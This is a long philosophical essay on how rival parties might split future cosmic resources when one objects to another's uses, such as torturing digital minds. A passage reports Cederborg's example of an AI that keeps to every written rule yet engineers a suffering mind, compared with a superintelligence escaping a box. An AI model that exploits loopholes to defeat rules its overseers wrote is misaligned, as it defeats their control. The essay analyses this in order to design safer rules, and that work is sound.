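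One of Sen's replies was that Gibbard's solution always sacrifices private rights when they conflict with unanimous preferences. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that nobody's meddling overrides anyone else's private wishes in this case. Prude's wish to control Lewd's reading outweighs only Prude's own wish not to read, and it does so because Prude ranks it higher.

Sen also pointed out that Lewd could hardly make sure Prude read the book once he had it. Chang treats this as a practical difficulty, which doesn't show that the trade would be bad if the two could carry it out.

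Finally, Sen suggested that Lewd or Prude might believe in minding one's own business and refuse the contract, even if both would be happier with it. Chang replies that in that case they don't both prefer the contract all things considered, so the Pareto principle no longer requires it. This reply works only if "preference" means what a person would choose, rather than what would make them happiest. That seems the right reading here, since it would be odd to force a benefit on someone who has turned it down on principle.

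Karni's own objection is more serious for parties who don't trust each other. In another of Gibbard's examples, Edwin wants to stay single but would marry Angelina rather than see her marry the judge. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, then to stay single, and lastly to marry the judge. If both are honest, Edwin uses his right to stay single and nobody marries.

But suppose Angelina pretends she would marry the judge rather than stay single. Edwin's insistence on staying single would then seem to lead to the outcome he likes least, so he loses his right and has to marry her. He could respond by pretending he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. Karni concludes that the result depends on the parties' personalities, what they know and how they negotiate. A party to a division could similarly exaggerate its disgust to make its neighbour give something up.

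The philosopher Robert Nozick answered Sen differently. He thought that people's rights fix certain features of the world and that society chooses only among the remaining possibilities. Suzumura traces a line of later work in game theory to this remark. Broadly, these theories treat a right as the freedom to choose one's own actions, not as the power to decide how society ranks two outcomes. A split gives B this kind of right. Nobody has to rank what B does in its half, so no circular ranking arises, but Alice still ends up with a blue house and Bob with a green one.

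Changing the definition of freedom may not help either. On the republican account, associated with Philip Pettit, people are free if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and faces a version of the same paradox.

Gibbard's solution is persuasive for Lewd and Prude because nobody else has a stake in the book. A and B could also agree to ignore each other's plans, but they can't waive the rights of the minds B intends to torment, so we have to know whose consent is needed before relying on unanimous consent.

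### Why not count everything?

The simplest policy would be to count every preference at full strength. Chang reports a well-known objection from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a small minority whose mere presence disgusts a prejudiced majority. Under this policy, the discomfort of a large enough majority can justify removing the minority.

The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantasies, because no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was intense enough to outweigh the Jews' suffering. Chang answers that weaker desires could outweigh it if enough people shared them. Suppose removal gives each member of the majority 1 unit of utility and takes 1,000 from each victim. Removal then increases total utility once the majority outnumbers the victims by more than 1,000 to 1. Giving hatred a tenth of its normal weight raises that ratio to 10,000 to 1, but for any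 weight above zero, some ratio is large enough. Chang therefore thinks that such preferences must count for nothing.

These ratios would be less fanciful in a division of the cosmos than Hare assumed, because a party that could create digital minds with few resources could create enough of them who share its disgust to reach such ratios.

Sen made a related point by comparing two cases. In one, a government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If each person ends up with the same utility in both cases, and only utility matters, then the two cases are equally good. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must care about where a person's satisfaction comes from, and so needs some way of sorting preferences.

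### Harsanyi on malice

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that our duties to other people rest on general goodwill, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of spite. On this view, a spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

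This rules out a sadist's wish to torment the minds in its share, but the implications for A's disgust at group marriage are less clear. A isn't malicious if it wishes B's people well and merely finds their marriages repellent. A believer who builds a hell because justice seems to require one may not be malicious either.

Harsanyi partly answered this by also excluding moral preferences from the total he wanted to maximise. That rules out the believer's preference for a hell and any disgust based on a moral view. But he originally counted sympathy for others as a personal preference. A's horror at the torment would then count if it came from sympathy but not if it came from moral conviction, and most horrified people feel both. According to Chang, Harsanyi later agreed with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin that all preferences about other people should be excluded.

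### Dworkin on external preferences

Dworkin would count only *personal* preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and not *external* preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one.

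Dworkin's argument starts from the idea that utilitarianism is attractive because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. If external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what they want depends partly on whether others like them or approve of how they live. Someone whom others despise then loses both to people who want the same resources and to people whose only stake is their contempt. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

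The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out a person's external preferences undercounts that person, since their wishes then get less than full weight. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting begs the question, because it depends on the assumption that these preferences shouldn't count in the first place.

Dworkin's other argument concerns political beliefs. A Nazi who wants Jews to get less because they are Jews holds a theory of justice that contradicts the equal weighing of preferences. Dworkin thought that a utilitarian can't treat such a theory as neutral data. Chang replies that someone can consistently think a theory false and still count the satisfaction its believers would get from seeing it put into practice. But a utilitarian who does this may sacrifice some people's personal interests to views they consider mistaken, just because those views are popular.

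Taken strictly, Dworkin's filter also excludes too many of people's preferences about their own lives. Some environmentalists recycle because of their moral beliefs. If the satisfaction they take in it doesn't count, a planner has a reason to make them stop. Chang therefore counts moral preferences about how to live one's own life and excludes only those about how others should live theirs. A could still ask B not to broadcast its weddings into A's share, as someone may ask not to encounter pornography in the street, but could not ask B to stop holding the weddings.

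Chang's version gives a sensible answer about group marriage, but it also excludes A's horror at the torment, because that is a preference about what happens to others. Removing all external preferences means setting h to zero, and the split then beats the lottery again for any party with concave own-share utility. Where only A objects and k = 1, A's calculated gain from splitting rises from −0.293 to 0.207, even though B torments its victims in its half just as before.

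If only A's and B's preferences count, filtering out A's concern for the victims removes the victims from the calculation, because that concern was the only way they entered it. Dworkin's filter need not have this result, because a victim's wish not to be in pain is a very strong personal preference. If the victims count in their own right, an arbiter can ignore A's horror and still have an overwhelming reason to stop B.

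### When both parties reject the filtered answer

Filtering also brings back Sen's conflict. With mutual all-or-nothing aversion at k = 1, both parties prefer the lottery, but their filtered preferences favour the split. An arbiter who relied on the filtered preferences would impose the split even though both parties would rather have the lottery.

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell think such results count against every principle of fairness. They claim that any standard that depends on something other than people's utilities will sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off. Chang avoids this by giving unanimous preferences priority and applying the filter only when people disagree. He admits that the resulting rankings violate some conditions that social choice theorists often impose, but thinks those conditions are too strict.

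On this approach, the two religious communities that regard each other's rites as desecration may draw lots if both want to. If only A objects, the parties disagree, so the filter applies and the arbiter should choose the split. The split is reasonable if A objects to B's marriages. If B is tormenting people, it is reasonable only if the arbiter also counts those people, and then A and B aren't the only ones who have to agree.

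Filtering objections is useful only as advice to someone who judges between the parties. A still cares about the objections an arbiter disregards, and if it can refuse the deal, it will decide based on all its preferences. Excluding A's disgust may show that B owes A nothing, but A may still refuse to divide the resource because of that disgust.

### Mill and the meaning of harm

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), concerns actions rather than preferences. Under it, society may coerce people only "to prevent harm to others". Their own good isn't a sufficient reason, nor is others' opinion that they would be wiser to act differently. B's group marriages are therefore B's own business if their members chose to enter them.

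A's disgust at B's marriages is unpleasant, but if distress of this kind counted as harm, the principle would protect only conduct that nobody minded, which hardly needs protection. Williams suggested one way to draw the line, which is that a utilitarian could disregard any discomfort that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. A's distress would then not count if it depended wholly on such a view. Damage to A's lungs from smoke at the weddings would still count, whatever A believed.

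Mill's principle, unlike a filter on external preferences, can explain what is wrong with tormenting people without appealing to A's distress. B harms the minds it torments, and that harm would be a reason to intervene even if A had never heard of them.

The difficult question is who counts as one of the "others". If the young of the Babyeaters in Yudkowsky's story count, then eating them is not a private custom, even though the Babyeaters might call it one. The same question arises for any minds that B creates inside its share.

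### The claims of created beings

An argument for counting them has three premises:

1. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, whoever made it and whatever it consists of.
2. A claim to a share is a claim to matter and energy. It doesn't include the right to do anything one likes to the beings one makes from them.
3. Tormenting such a being for one's own ends wrongs it, whether or not anyone else finds out or minds.

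If these are true, a ban on B's torture chambers does not have to depend on anyone's distaste. A objects on the victims' behalf, as a guardian would for a child, and the victims' claim is just as strong if A is indifferent or nobody in A's share knows they exist.

B might reject the second premise by arguing that everything in its share, including the minds, comes from its own resources. But a child's body also comes from food its parents provided, and nobody thinks this entitles them to torture the child. B would have to explain why making a mind from its own resources is different.

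The third premise faces a harder objection. The victims would not exist if B had not created them, so it seems odd to say that B has made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. One reply is that a life of nothing but torment is bad for the person who lives it, even with no alternative life to compare it with. Another is that B could stop at any moment once the being exists, so each further hour of torment makes the being worse off than if B had stopped.

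These replies are weaker if the created beings have good lives overall. Suppose B creates workers who enjoy most of their lives but feel pain when they make mistakes, as the robots in Tomasik's example might. The workers may be glad to exist, and a ban on creating them would not obviously be for their sake. But they could still complain about pain that B could easily have removed. So the standing of created beings supports a ban on miserable lives much more clearly than a ban on every use that involves some suffering.

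A might also use imaginary victims as an excuse to interfere. One test is whether A would drop its objection if the beings were content and B kept all its resources. An opponent of torture should drop it, but the fundamentalists who regard extremely happy digital minds as abominations would still object, so they can't claim to speak for those minds.

If B's cruelty is proportional to its share, the victims' claim favours neither the split nor the lottery, because each possible victim faces the same risk under both. Each would also have a complaint against B no matter where B got its resources. The victims need a limit that applies to whoever holds the resources.

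### Which artificial beings can suffer

The first premise covers only beings that can suffer, and people disagree deeply about whether a digital mind could be one of them. Some philosophers think that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of, so a sufficiently faithful computer model of a suffering brain would also suffer. Others think that feeling requires a living body or some physical property of brains that ordinary computers lack, so the model would only simulate suffering.

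Behaviour is poor evidence of whether a system has feelings, because B can design that behaviour. B could train a system without feelings to scream, or one with feelings to say that it was happy. Even people who agree that some digital minds could suffer may disagree about simple ones, such as a small program that learns from penalties.

Which of the two test cases B's use resembles depends on whether the minds in B's simulated hell can feel. If they can't, B is doing something like staging an unpleasant play, and A's horror deserves no more weight than its disgust at group marriage. If they can, B is torturing people. Moral argument about preferences can't settle this question, because A and B could agree on every moral principle and still disagree about whether the minds feel anything.

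One response is to weight the victims' interests by the chance that they have any. If there is a 10 per cent chance that 1,000 minds can suffer, the expected number of victims is 100. But very small chances then matter when the numbers are large. With 10¹⁵ programs and a one-in-a-billion chance that programs of that kind can suffer, the expected number of victims is a million, so A could object to almost any large computing project.

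When it is unclear whether a use causes suffering, its purpose can help decide whether an objection should count. If suffering is only a possible side effect, B may be able to switch to a design less likely to cause it, and even a small chance of suffering is enough reason to ask B to switch if it would lose little by doing so. If B wants its victims to suffer, it can't easily defend the use by claiming that they feel nothing, because a party that believed this would have no reason to refuse an imitation that everyone agreed was painless.

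### Cederborg's rule

One could give people a say over preferences that refer to them, instead of sorting preferences by whether they concern oneself or others. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, proposes this for an AI that acts on the combined wishes of a large group. The AI takes a preference about a person into account only if the preference counts as concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI doing so. The same rule applies to everyone in the group.

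Cederborg arrived at the rule through a thought experiment about a parliament in which a few fanatics want others punished, but the worry applies to any AI that does what a group of billions wants. The other members decide which preferences about any one person the AI adopts, and that person has no meaningful influence on the decision. Cederborg addresses the argument to people who would not want to live under such an AI. Cederborg doesn't claim that this lack of influence is objectively bad, and accepts that someone who hates all humans would see no problem with it.

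The rule avoids the main defect of Dworkin's filter. A's horror at B's torture chambers counts because it is concern for the victims' well-being, while B's wish to torment them does not count. A's disgust at group marriage counts only if the people in the marriages would approve of the AI considering it.

But the exception for concern allows paternalism. Suppose A believes that group marriage ruins people's characters or damns their souls, and wants to end it for their own good. Read literally, the exception covers A's objection, because A is concerned for their well-being. In experiments by Ambuehl and colleagues, people who took options away from others mostly believed that they were helping. Mill's principle rules out such interference even if it is well meant. To do the same, Cederborg's rule would need a definition of well-being that left more to the judgement of the person affected,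 or a further clause that let her reject others' concern.

The rule also might not protect people who don't yet exist. Cederborg applies it to each individual in the set the AI is "pointed at", which in the example is a large group of existing humans. The AI in the thought experiment does torment newly created minds, but it does so to hurt existing people who care about them. The rule removes that wish because it is about the existing people. If B wants to create and torment minds that nobody else cares about, its wish is about beings outside the set, so the rule as written doesn't remove it.

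The obvious extension is to include anyone who would exist if the AI acted on the preference. B's wish to create sufferers would then be about those sufferers and would fail the test of concern. A utilitarian's wish to create happy people would pass, at least if it were for those people's sake. The fundamentalists' wish to prevent happy digital minds would count only if those minds would approve.

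Relying on the new minds' approval is a problem, however, because B designs them and could make them approve of their own torment. A person who already exists can veto preferences about her because her values don't come from the party that wants to use her, whereas the new minds' values would come from B. It would be safer to ignore approval that a creator has designed into a mind and consider only the mind's well-being, though someone would then have to judge what is good for a mind that sincerely disagrees.

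Even with this extension, the rule governs only what an AI does on behalf of a whole group. If B controls its own share and machines, it can torment the minds it creates even if a shared AI gives no weight to B's wishes.

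## Rules on what each party may do with its share

If A detests one thing B would do with its share, the parties have an option besides a plain split or a lottery. They can divide the resources and agree that nobody may use any portion in that way. This rule, called a *use constraint*, binds whoever holds the resources. If B keeps to it, the harm term h drops out of A's utility, and A still gets the insurance gain from splitting.

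Take the earlier case in which only A objects, with all-or-nothing harm (k = 1), equal claims and square-root utility. Suppose B can do most of what it wants without the forbidden use, so the rule makes B's share worth a tenth less to B.

| Arrangement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Split without a rule | −0.293 | 0.707 |
| Lottery without a rule | 0 | 0.5 |
| Split with the rule | 0.707 | 0.636 |

Both parties prefer a split with the rule to the lottery. B likes a split without the rule even more, so it will accept the rule only if that split isn't available or A offers it something in return.

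The rule can reduce the value of B's share by up to 29.3 per cent before B would rather draw lots without any rule. If both parties object with k = 1, the lottery is worth 0 to each of them, so a rule that reduces the value of their shares even more can work. If the two religious communities both gave up their rites, and this destroyed nine tenths of what their shares were worth to them, each would still get about 0.07, which is more than the lottery would give them.

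### When a rule is cheap

Tomasik's bargain between deep ecologists and animal welfarists shows how a rule can address one party's concern with a smaller loss to the other. The parties remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, but the ecologists lose only 40 of their 100 points because, Tomasik supposes, they care more about the diversity of species and about large, majestic animals than about the number of termites and cockroaches.

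If the ecologists valued every animal equally, the same rule would leave them with 40 points, and they would refuse it because they could expect 50 from an even contest. The bargain works because the two sides rank the animals differently. Tomasik draws this as a curve showing the most one side can get for each amount the other gets. The expected results of a contest lie on a straight line between total victory for one side and total victory for the other, and the curve bulges above that line unless their values are exact opposites. His figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured such a curve for real ecologists.

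B therefore loses little from a rule against suffering if the suffering is a side effect that B can avoid, or if B can give up the part it values least. B loses a lot if it wants the suffering. A fanatic who mainly wants to build a hell would lose nearly everything under a ban on torture, and would prefer an unrestricted lottery. The other parties may still be right to impose the ban for the victims' sake, but they can't expect the fanatic to agree to it as an improvement.

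### Nozick's framework and the Archipelago

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick proposed a well-known scheme of this kind, the "framework for utopia", a minimal state within which people form whatever communities they like. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, reconstructs the thought experiment behind it. Anyone can create a world by imagining it, and its inhabitants can leave by imagining worlds of their own. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can think of another stable world they would rather live in. People want different things, so there will be many stable worlds, each the best possible for those who live there.

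In real communities, unlike imagined worlds, people might stay somewhere they dislike because moving is hard or because communities can use force. Nozick's framework addresses the use of force by forbidding coercion. Bader stresses that the framework restricts only what communities do to others. A community of "imperialists", who think it right to force their way of life on everyone, may therefore exist and run its own affairs on imperialist principles, provided it leaves its neighbours alone.

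Nozick's framework is meant to satisfy only people's preferences about the community they belong to. According to Bader, these can in principle all be satisfied together, but preferences about other people's communities often can't. If A wants B's people to live one way and they want to live another, they can't both get what they want. The framework therefore protects A's use of its own share but does nothing about A's objections to how B uses its share.

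The framework might still rule out B's torture chambers, because membership of a community has to be voluntary and a mind that B builds and torments hasn't chosen to stay. This protects the mind only if the framework counts it as a member of B's community rather than as B's property.

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) gives a longer list of limits. Groups of like-minded people settle a newly discovered chain of islands, each under its own charter, and a central government called UniGov does the following:

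- It stops communities from making war on one another.
- It stops harmful spillovers, such as carbon emissions that threaten other islands.
- It lets each community decide how much outside information to receive, so nobody can broadcast unwanted media at it.
- It guarantees that anyone can leave, and pays for the journey.
- It regulates how communities raise children, and teaches every child about the other communities.
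- It may tax people who use one community's expensive schools and then move to avoid paying for them.

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* treats the right to leave as the core protection, because without it some communities would practise slavery or oppress minorities. But this right is of little use to people who don't know about it or have learned to feel guilty for wanting to go, so Alexander adds the rules about children, which he admits aren't a perfect solution.

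They would work even less well for artificial minds. Forethought points out that people could design digital minds that never complain about servitude. Such a mind would not ask UniGov to help it leave, whatever it had been taught. A rule to protect these minds has to restrict what B may create, because a right to leave would apply only after they had been designed not to use it.

### A universe for each person

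One could try to prevent conflict between neighbours by giving each person a separate universe. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes simulated universes, each run by a superintelligent AI that adapts it to one person's values. This would avoid having to merge people's values, which he regards as the hardest part of making AI serve all of humanity. People could visit one another's universes, or share one as long as they kept the option of a "divorce".

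Yampolskiy doesn't require these universes to be fair or free of apparent suffering. A user could be a king, a slave or a villain. The other characters would be *philosophical zombies*, beings that behave exactly as if they were conscious but feel nothing. If B wanted only the spectacle, it could then have its hell without hurting anyone, but someone would have to make sure the characters felt nothing.

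Yampolskiy also acknowledges a weakness in his approach, which is that some agents may want to stop others from living as they choose, and might try to sabotage other people's universes or the physical world that runs them. He claims that his approach is strictly better only for agents "not valuing decreasing quality of value alignment for other agents", which excludes anyone who wants others to get less of what they want. It arguably excludes A too, since A would want B's universe to suit B less well if B's ideal universe contained torture.

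*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) puts explicit limits on a similar arrangement. Each person gets a separate utopia, designed by an AI advocate that works out what the person would want on reflection. Baseline rules apply to everyone, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using a personal utopia as a weapon. The first rule covers moral objections by protecting beings inside a utopia, and the second protects people outside it from physical attacks. Roko deliberately left out the details, and much of the discussion beneath the proposal is about whether anyone could fill them in.

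### How a clever AI might get round the rules

Thomas Cederborg raised the main objection in the comments on Roko's proposal. He assumed that the rules work perfectly as written and described how an AI could obey them all and still do what they were meant to prevent.

In his example, Bob wants an ethical AI to build his utopia. He wishes nobody any harm, but he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. The rules forbid Bob's AI to torture anyone and allow it to create only minds that enthusiastically consent to being created. The AI therefore designs OldSteve, a person Steve could have become under particular circumstances, who consents because he believes he has a duty to exist. OldSteve then suffers terribly because of how his own mind works, without anyone torturing him. Steve would be horrified, because he regards OldSteve as a version of himself. Bob's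 AI can also make many slightly different copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a long time.

Another rule could close this gap, but Cederborg thinks adding one would not address the underlying problem. He compares the rules to a box that people build to contain an AI cleverer than they are. Even if they fix every flaw they notice, the AI may find one that no human would have noticed, so it is safer not to build an AI that aims to escape. Similarly, he would rather prevent Bob's AI from adopting the aim of punishing Steve than try to list everything it must not do.

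Roko first replied that this is a problem only if the advocates are much more capable than the AIs that police them, and he saw no reason why they would be. That would answer an objection about enforcement, but Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement. AIs that enforce the rules exactly would not stop anyone from making OldSteve, because the rules don't forbid it. Roko added that humans wouldn't have to write the rules alone, because AIs could help negotiate them. This reply is more promising, since the people looking for gaps in the rules would no longer be the only ones with superhuman help, but Cederborg doubts that it's easy to find a fair starting point for such negotiations.

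Roko also relied on isolation. Most crimes happen between people who live near each other, and few people pursue vendettas overseas. He suggested a "cosmic block", which would prevent a utopia's owner from knowing that particular people exist. Bob's AI could hardly punish Steve without knowing about him. Cederborg answered that Steve would have left traces in everyone he influenced, from which a clever AI might work out who he was. Removing these traces would require erasing parts of almost every memory in which people talked about him. Roko recognized that Bob's AI might instead invent someone like Steve and mistreat them, and said he had no fully satisfactory answer.

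Cederborg is probably right that a fixed list of rules won't stop a much cleverer opponent. But his example exploits a rule that bans an act, torture. A rule that bans an outcome, such as creating minds whose lives are mostly miserable, would stop OldSteve, though it may have gaps too. Whether A still prefers the split depends on how bad the remaining gaps are, and if each new rule removes the worst thing B can still do, the harm should shrink. This helps little if A's objection is all-or-nothing, because then one gap that B exploits is as bad as having no rules.

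The objection is also much weaker when suffering is a side effect. A company that wants efficient robots may look for the cheapest design the rules allow, and that design might happen to be painful, but the company has no reason to look for ingenious ways to make the robots suffer within the rules. Written rules are most reliable in the cases where they also require the least sacrifice.

### Writing a definition and checking it

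A rule can be worth having even if a party sometimes breaks it. Suppose B breaks it with probability b, causing A an all-or-nothing harm of k. With equal claims, the split is worth 0.707 − bk to A, while a lottery with no rule is worth 0.5 − 0.5k. If b is below one half, A prefers the split no matter how strongly it objects to B's use, because the harm is less likely under the split than under the lottery. A party with a claim to nine tenths needs a more reliable rule, because it has only a 10 per cent chance of losing the lottery.

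Enforcement must be more reliable if the parties could attach the same rule to the lottery. If B would break the rule with probability b whether it received a share or won the lottery, A prefers the split only if b is below 0.414/k. For k = 10, that limit is about 4 per cent.

Parties must define what a rule prohibits before they can enforce it. Roko thinks informed consent is the neatest boundary for torture, perhaps combined with a test of how much of a being's existence is miserable, but he doubts there is a sharp line. He expects that most people, given enough resources, would want a world full of others who look up to them, and being low in someone else's hierarchy is a mild harm even to those who accept it. His example is a man who lives in a volcano lair with companions he has created to adore him. The companions might have better lives elsewhere. But if a rule prevented the man from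 creating them, he might sit alone playing video games, and they would never have lives they would have enjoyed.

The parties could avoid some of these disputes by listing the kinds of minds that people may create, instead of the ways they may not treat those minds. B could then use only designs that inspectors had already approved. An approved list would leave fewer loopholes, but it would also forbid every harmless design that inspectors had not yet checked. A party that wants to explore strange new forms of experience would lose most of what it values.

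Someone then has to look inside B's computers. B may reasonably refuse, because an inspector who can find a tormented mind can also read everyone's private thoughts and copy B's inventions. Roko's cosmic block makes an exception for a few fixed tests, such as whether torture is happening. In principle, an AI inspector could examine everything, report only a yes or no, and delete what it had seen. Both parties would have to trust the inspector, and B would have to show it the real computation rather than a harmless copy.

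How much checking A needs depends on how the harm, as A judges it, grows with the number of computers B misuses. If the harm is proportional to that number and B hides a hundredth of its computers from inspection, the hidden computers can cause at most a hundredth of the harm that B's whole share could. Inspectors can then concentrate on power stations and large data centres. But if A finds any instance of torture intolerable, a single hidden machine can do as much harm as the whole share, so A needs to search everything.

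### Rules across light-years

Distance makes this harder. Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which is about 110 million light-years across. The most distant members would send digital copies of their representatives to the centre. The copies would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take another 55 million to come back. If the supercluster held together for a trillion years, it could hold roughly 10,000 rounds of talks, or fewer given the expansion of space. Signals would also need relay stations, since by one estimate Tomasik uses, a 22-terawatt transmission would be detectable only up to about 720 light-years away.

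A congress can pass rules at this pace, but it would struggle to find out whether anyone obeys them. The factions could send inspectors home with the representatives, and a galaxy breaking the rules could destroy these inspectors. Tomasik considers making each galaxy prove at the next session that it had not interfered with them, but doubts that this is possible. Even if the congress learned of a breach, it is unclear who could remedy it.

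A single galaxy is easier to govern. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a round of talks would take around 100,000 years instead of 110 million. Tomasik points out that it contains 100 to 400 billion stars, so a compromise within one galaxy would still be very valuable.

Punishment is slower than detection, because ships travel more slowly than light. If B started tormenting minds in Andromeda, the victims would suffer for more than five million years before anyone from the Milky Way could reach them, and B might then be able to hold off the rescuers.

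The threat of punishment might still deter B, but it works badly against a party that would gladly lose its galaxy in five million years in return for what it can do until then. Force can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In Alexander's Archipelago, UniGov burns the city of any community that tries to stop someone from leaving, and any prisoners living there would burn too.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

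The parties wouldn't need to police distant galaxies if the machines that settled them couldn't break the rules. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could enable "iron-clad contracts", which would let parties who don't trust each other make deals. One way would be to build the agreement into every probe and AI that B sends out, so that B's own systems would not run a forbidden computation.

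*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the stronger claim that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values without error and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. If so, a rule on how each party uses its share could outlast everyone who agreed to it.

Tomasik is much less confident. He thinks it would be very hard to make digital agents keep their goals for billions of years, because such complex systems will keep learning and changing. Agents in galaxies that don't communicate might slowly develop different beliefs and values, and eventually fight. He wrote this in 2013, before today's AI systems existed. Those systems don't settle the question, because nobody has tried to keep a learning system following a rule for even a century.

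The two views are partly about different things. Error correction can preserve the text of a rule almost indefinitely, but applying the text is harder. A rule that forbids creating miserable minds will have to be applied to kinds of minds that nobody imagined when it was written, and two systems with identical copies of the rule could reach different conclusions about them. Finnveden and his co-authors believe that sufficiently capable institutions could handle such cases too. But they claim only that this is technically possible, not that rival parties would build such institutions or allow them into their own shares.

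Cederborg's worry also applies, in a different form, to self-enforcing contracts. Such a contract enforces its terms as written, including any mistakes, and the parties may be unable to correct them. The risk is modest for side effects, because nobody is looking for gaps. But a party with hostile aims could study the contract before signing and agree to it because it had found a gap.

### Agreeing before anyone leaves

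Self-enforcing rules are easiest to set up while all the parties are still near the Earth, because A's experts can examine the design of B's probes and the parties can discuss a disagreement within days. Tomasik calls bargaining on Earth "fast, reliable, and verifiable" for this reason. One inspection before launch could replace ongoing inspections afterwards if the probes' goals stay fixed. The parties would also have to launch together or watch each other closely, since one secret probe could found a settlement not bound by the rules.

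But an early agreement reflects the balance of power at the time. Tomasik would not want the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering to settle too soon, because it is small now and might grow. He compares the movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Waiting can also be a mistake. Groupon, an online discount company, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

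Forethought notes that the timing of a bargain can change its outcome even if the parties' power stays the same, because people become harder to satisfy once they are rich. Bargaining early would therefore suit parties who hope to get others to give up their wishes in return for little.

Another reason to hesitate is that people don't yet know which artificial systems can suffer. A permanent rule written now might protect programs that feel nothing and leave out the minds that suffer most. The parties could agree on the rule's purpose at the start and let a later body decide which systems it covers. But they would have to decide who sits on that body before they knew how much would depend on its decisions.

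### Bans that go too far

Once the parties have a way to forbid torture, they can use it to forbid other things. Forethought warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban activities that it doesn't much value but that minorities value highly. If they held a majority, the religious fundamentalists who regard happy digital minds as abominations could outlaw them everywhere. The utilitarians would then keep their galaxies but could do almost none of what they wanted there.

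A minority may even agree to this. A party with square-root utility and a claim to a tenth of the stock would accept a rule that took away up to 68 per cent of the value of its share, because its chance of winning an unrestricted lottery is so low. A weak party's consent to a harsh rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is fair to it.

Alexander sees the same danger in ordinary politics. He distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which lets a government act only against violence and theft, from a loose one, which also lets it act against indirect damage to society. Under the loose principle, people can argue that gay marriage spreads disease, or that religious schools lead to hate crimes, and demand a ban on either. Such arguments never end, so in practice the stronger side wins. He prefers neutral rules that people can follow without first deciding who is right. But few people accept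 the strict principle in full, and UniGov's duties go beyond it.

Bader goes further and argues that any restriction beyond Nozick's minimal state favours some ideas of utopia over others, because some people would prefer a community without it. The only exception is a restriction on something nobody wants to do, which has no effect. So one can't defend a ban on torture as neutral between everyone's ideals. One has to argue that the victims' claims outweigh the torturer's ideal, and that argument isn't available for a ban on happy minds.

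The parties could instead drop the list and let each party veto any use it can't bear. This would cover uses that nobody thought of when writing the list, but with many parties the vetoes could block almost everything. If each party independently objects to one in twenty of the things its neighbours want to do, a given use has a 63 per cent chance of avoiding every veto when there are ten parties, but only a 0.6 per cent chance when there are a hundred.

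Requiring parties to give up resources for a veto might discourage trivial ones. Roko suggested that anyone could stop a computation in another utopia by giving up as many resources as the computation uses, after which both sets of resources would be destroyed. A would not give up a galaxy to prevent a wedding, but it could stop a small torture chamber by giving up very little. Since both sides would lose resources, they would have a reason to negotiate first.

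Having to give up resources in order to destroy someone else's deters only people who still want what they would give up. Cederborg imagines ten people with equal shares who want to live for a long time and need very little. If each gives up nine tenths of a share, they can destroy everything that nine other people have and still have all they need. A majority of 55 per cent with modest needs could give up 45 per cent of all the resources to destroy everyone else's 45 per cent, and still have 10 per cent left. Satiable wants make a split attractive when each party cares only about its own share, but they also make this kind of veto dangerous.

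A veto doesn't reliably close gaps in the rules either, because people can use it only against things they know about. Steve could in principle pay to stop what is happening to OldSteve. But if the only permitted test is for torture, the result will be negative and Steve won't learn that there is anything to stop.

For most parties, a short list of bans is less risky than a general veto. A gap in the list harms a party only if some neighbour wants to exploit it, whereas a general veto restricts everyone from the start. A party that finds any torture intolerable may reasonably disagree, and could reasonably ask for close inspection as well as a ban. The list could stay short and still change over time if new bans to protect suffering beings required good evidence that those beings suffer, and any other new ban required the agreement of the parties who would have to give something up.

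## Paying a party not to use its share in a certain way

A party that would lose too much from a ban may still agree to one if it is compensated. If A strongly objects to what B plans to do with its half of the resources, A can offer B part of its own half in return for a promise not to do it. Economists have studied such *side payments* since the 1960s, mostly in disputes over noise, smoke and stray animals. Their best-known result is that neighbours who can bargain freely will settle these disputes efficiently, whichever side the law favours.

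### Bargaining between neighbours

In Victorian London, a confectioner had run two noisy mortars in his kitchen for decades when the doctor next door built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. The noise kept the doctor from listening to his patients' chests, so he sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, pointed out that the confectioner could still pay the doctor to put up with the noise if the mortars added more to the confectioner's income than they took from the doctor's. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have paid him to stop, and would have done so if quiet was worth more to him than the mortars were to the confectioner.

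Coase also gives the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land, where a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the law requires the rancher to pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep the steer, so he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him, so the law affects who pays but not how many cattle he keeps.

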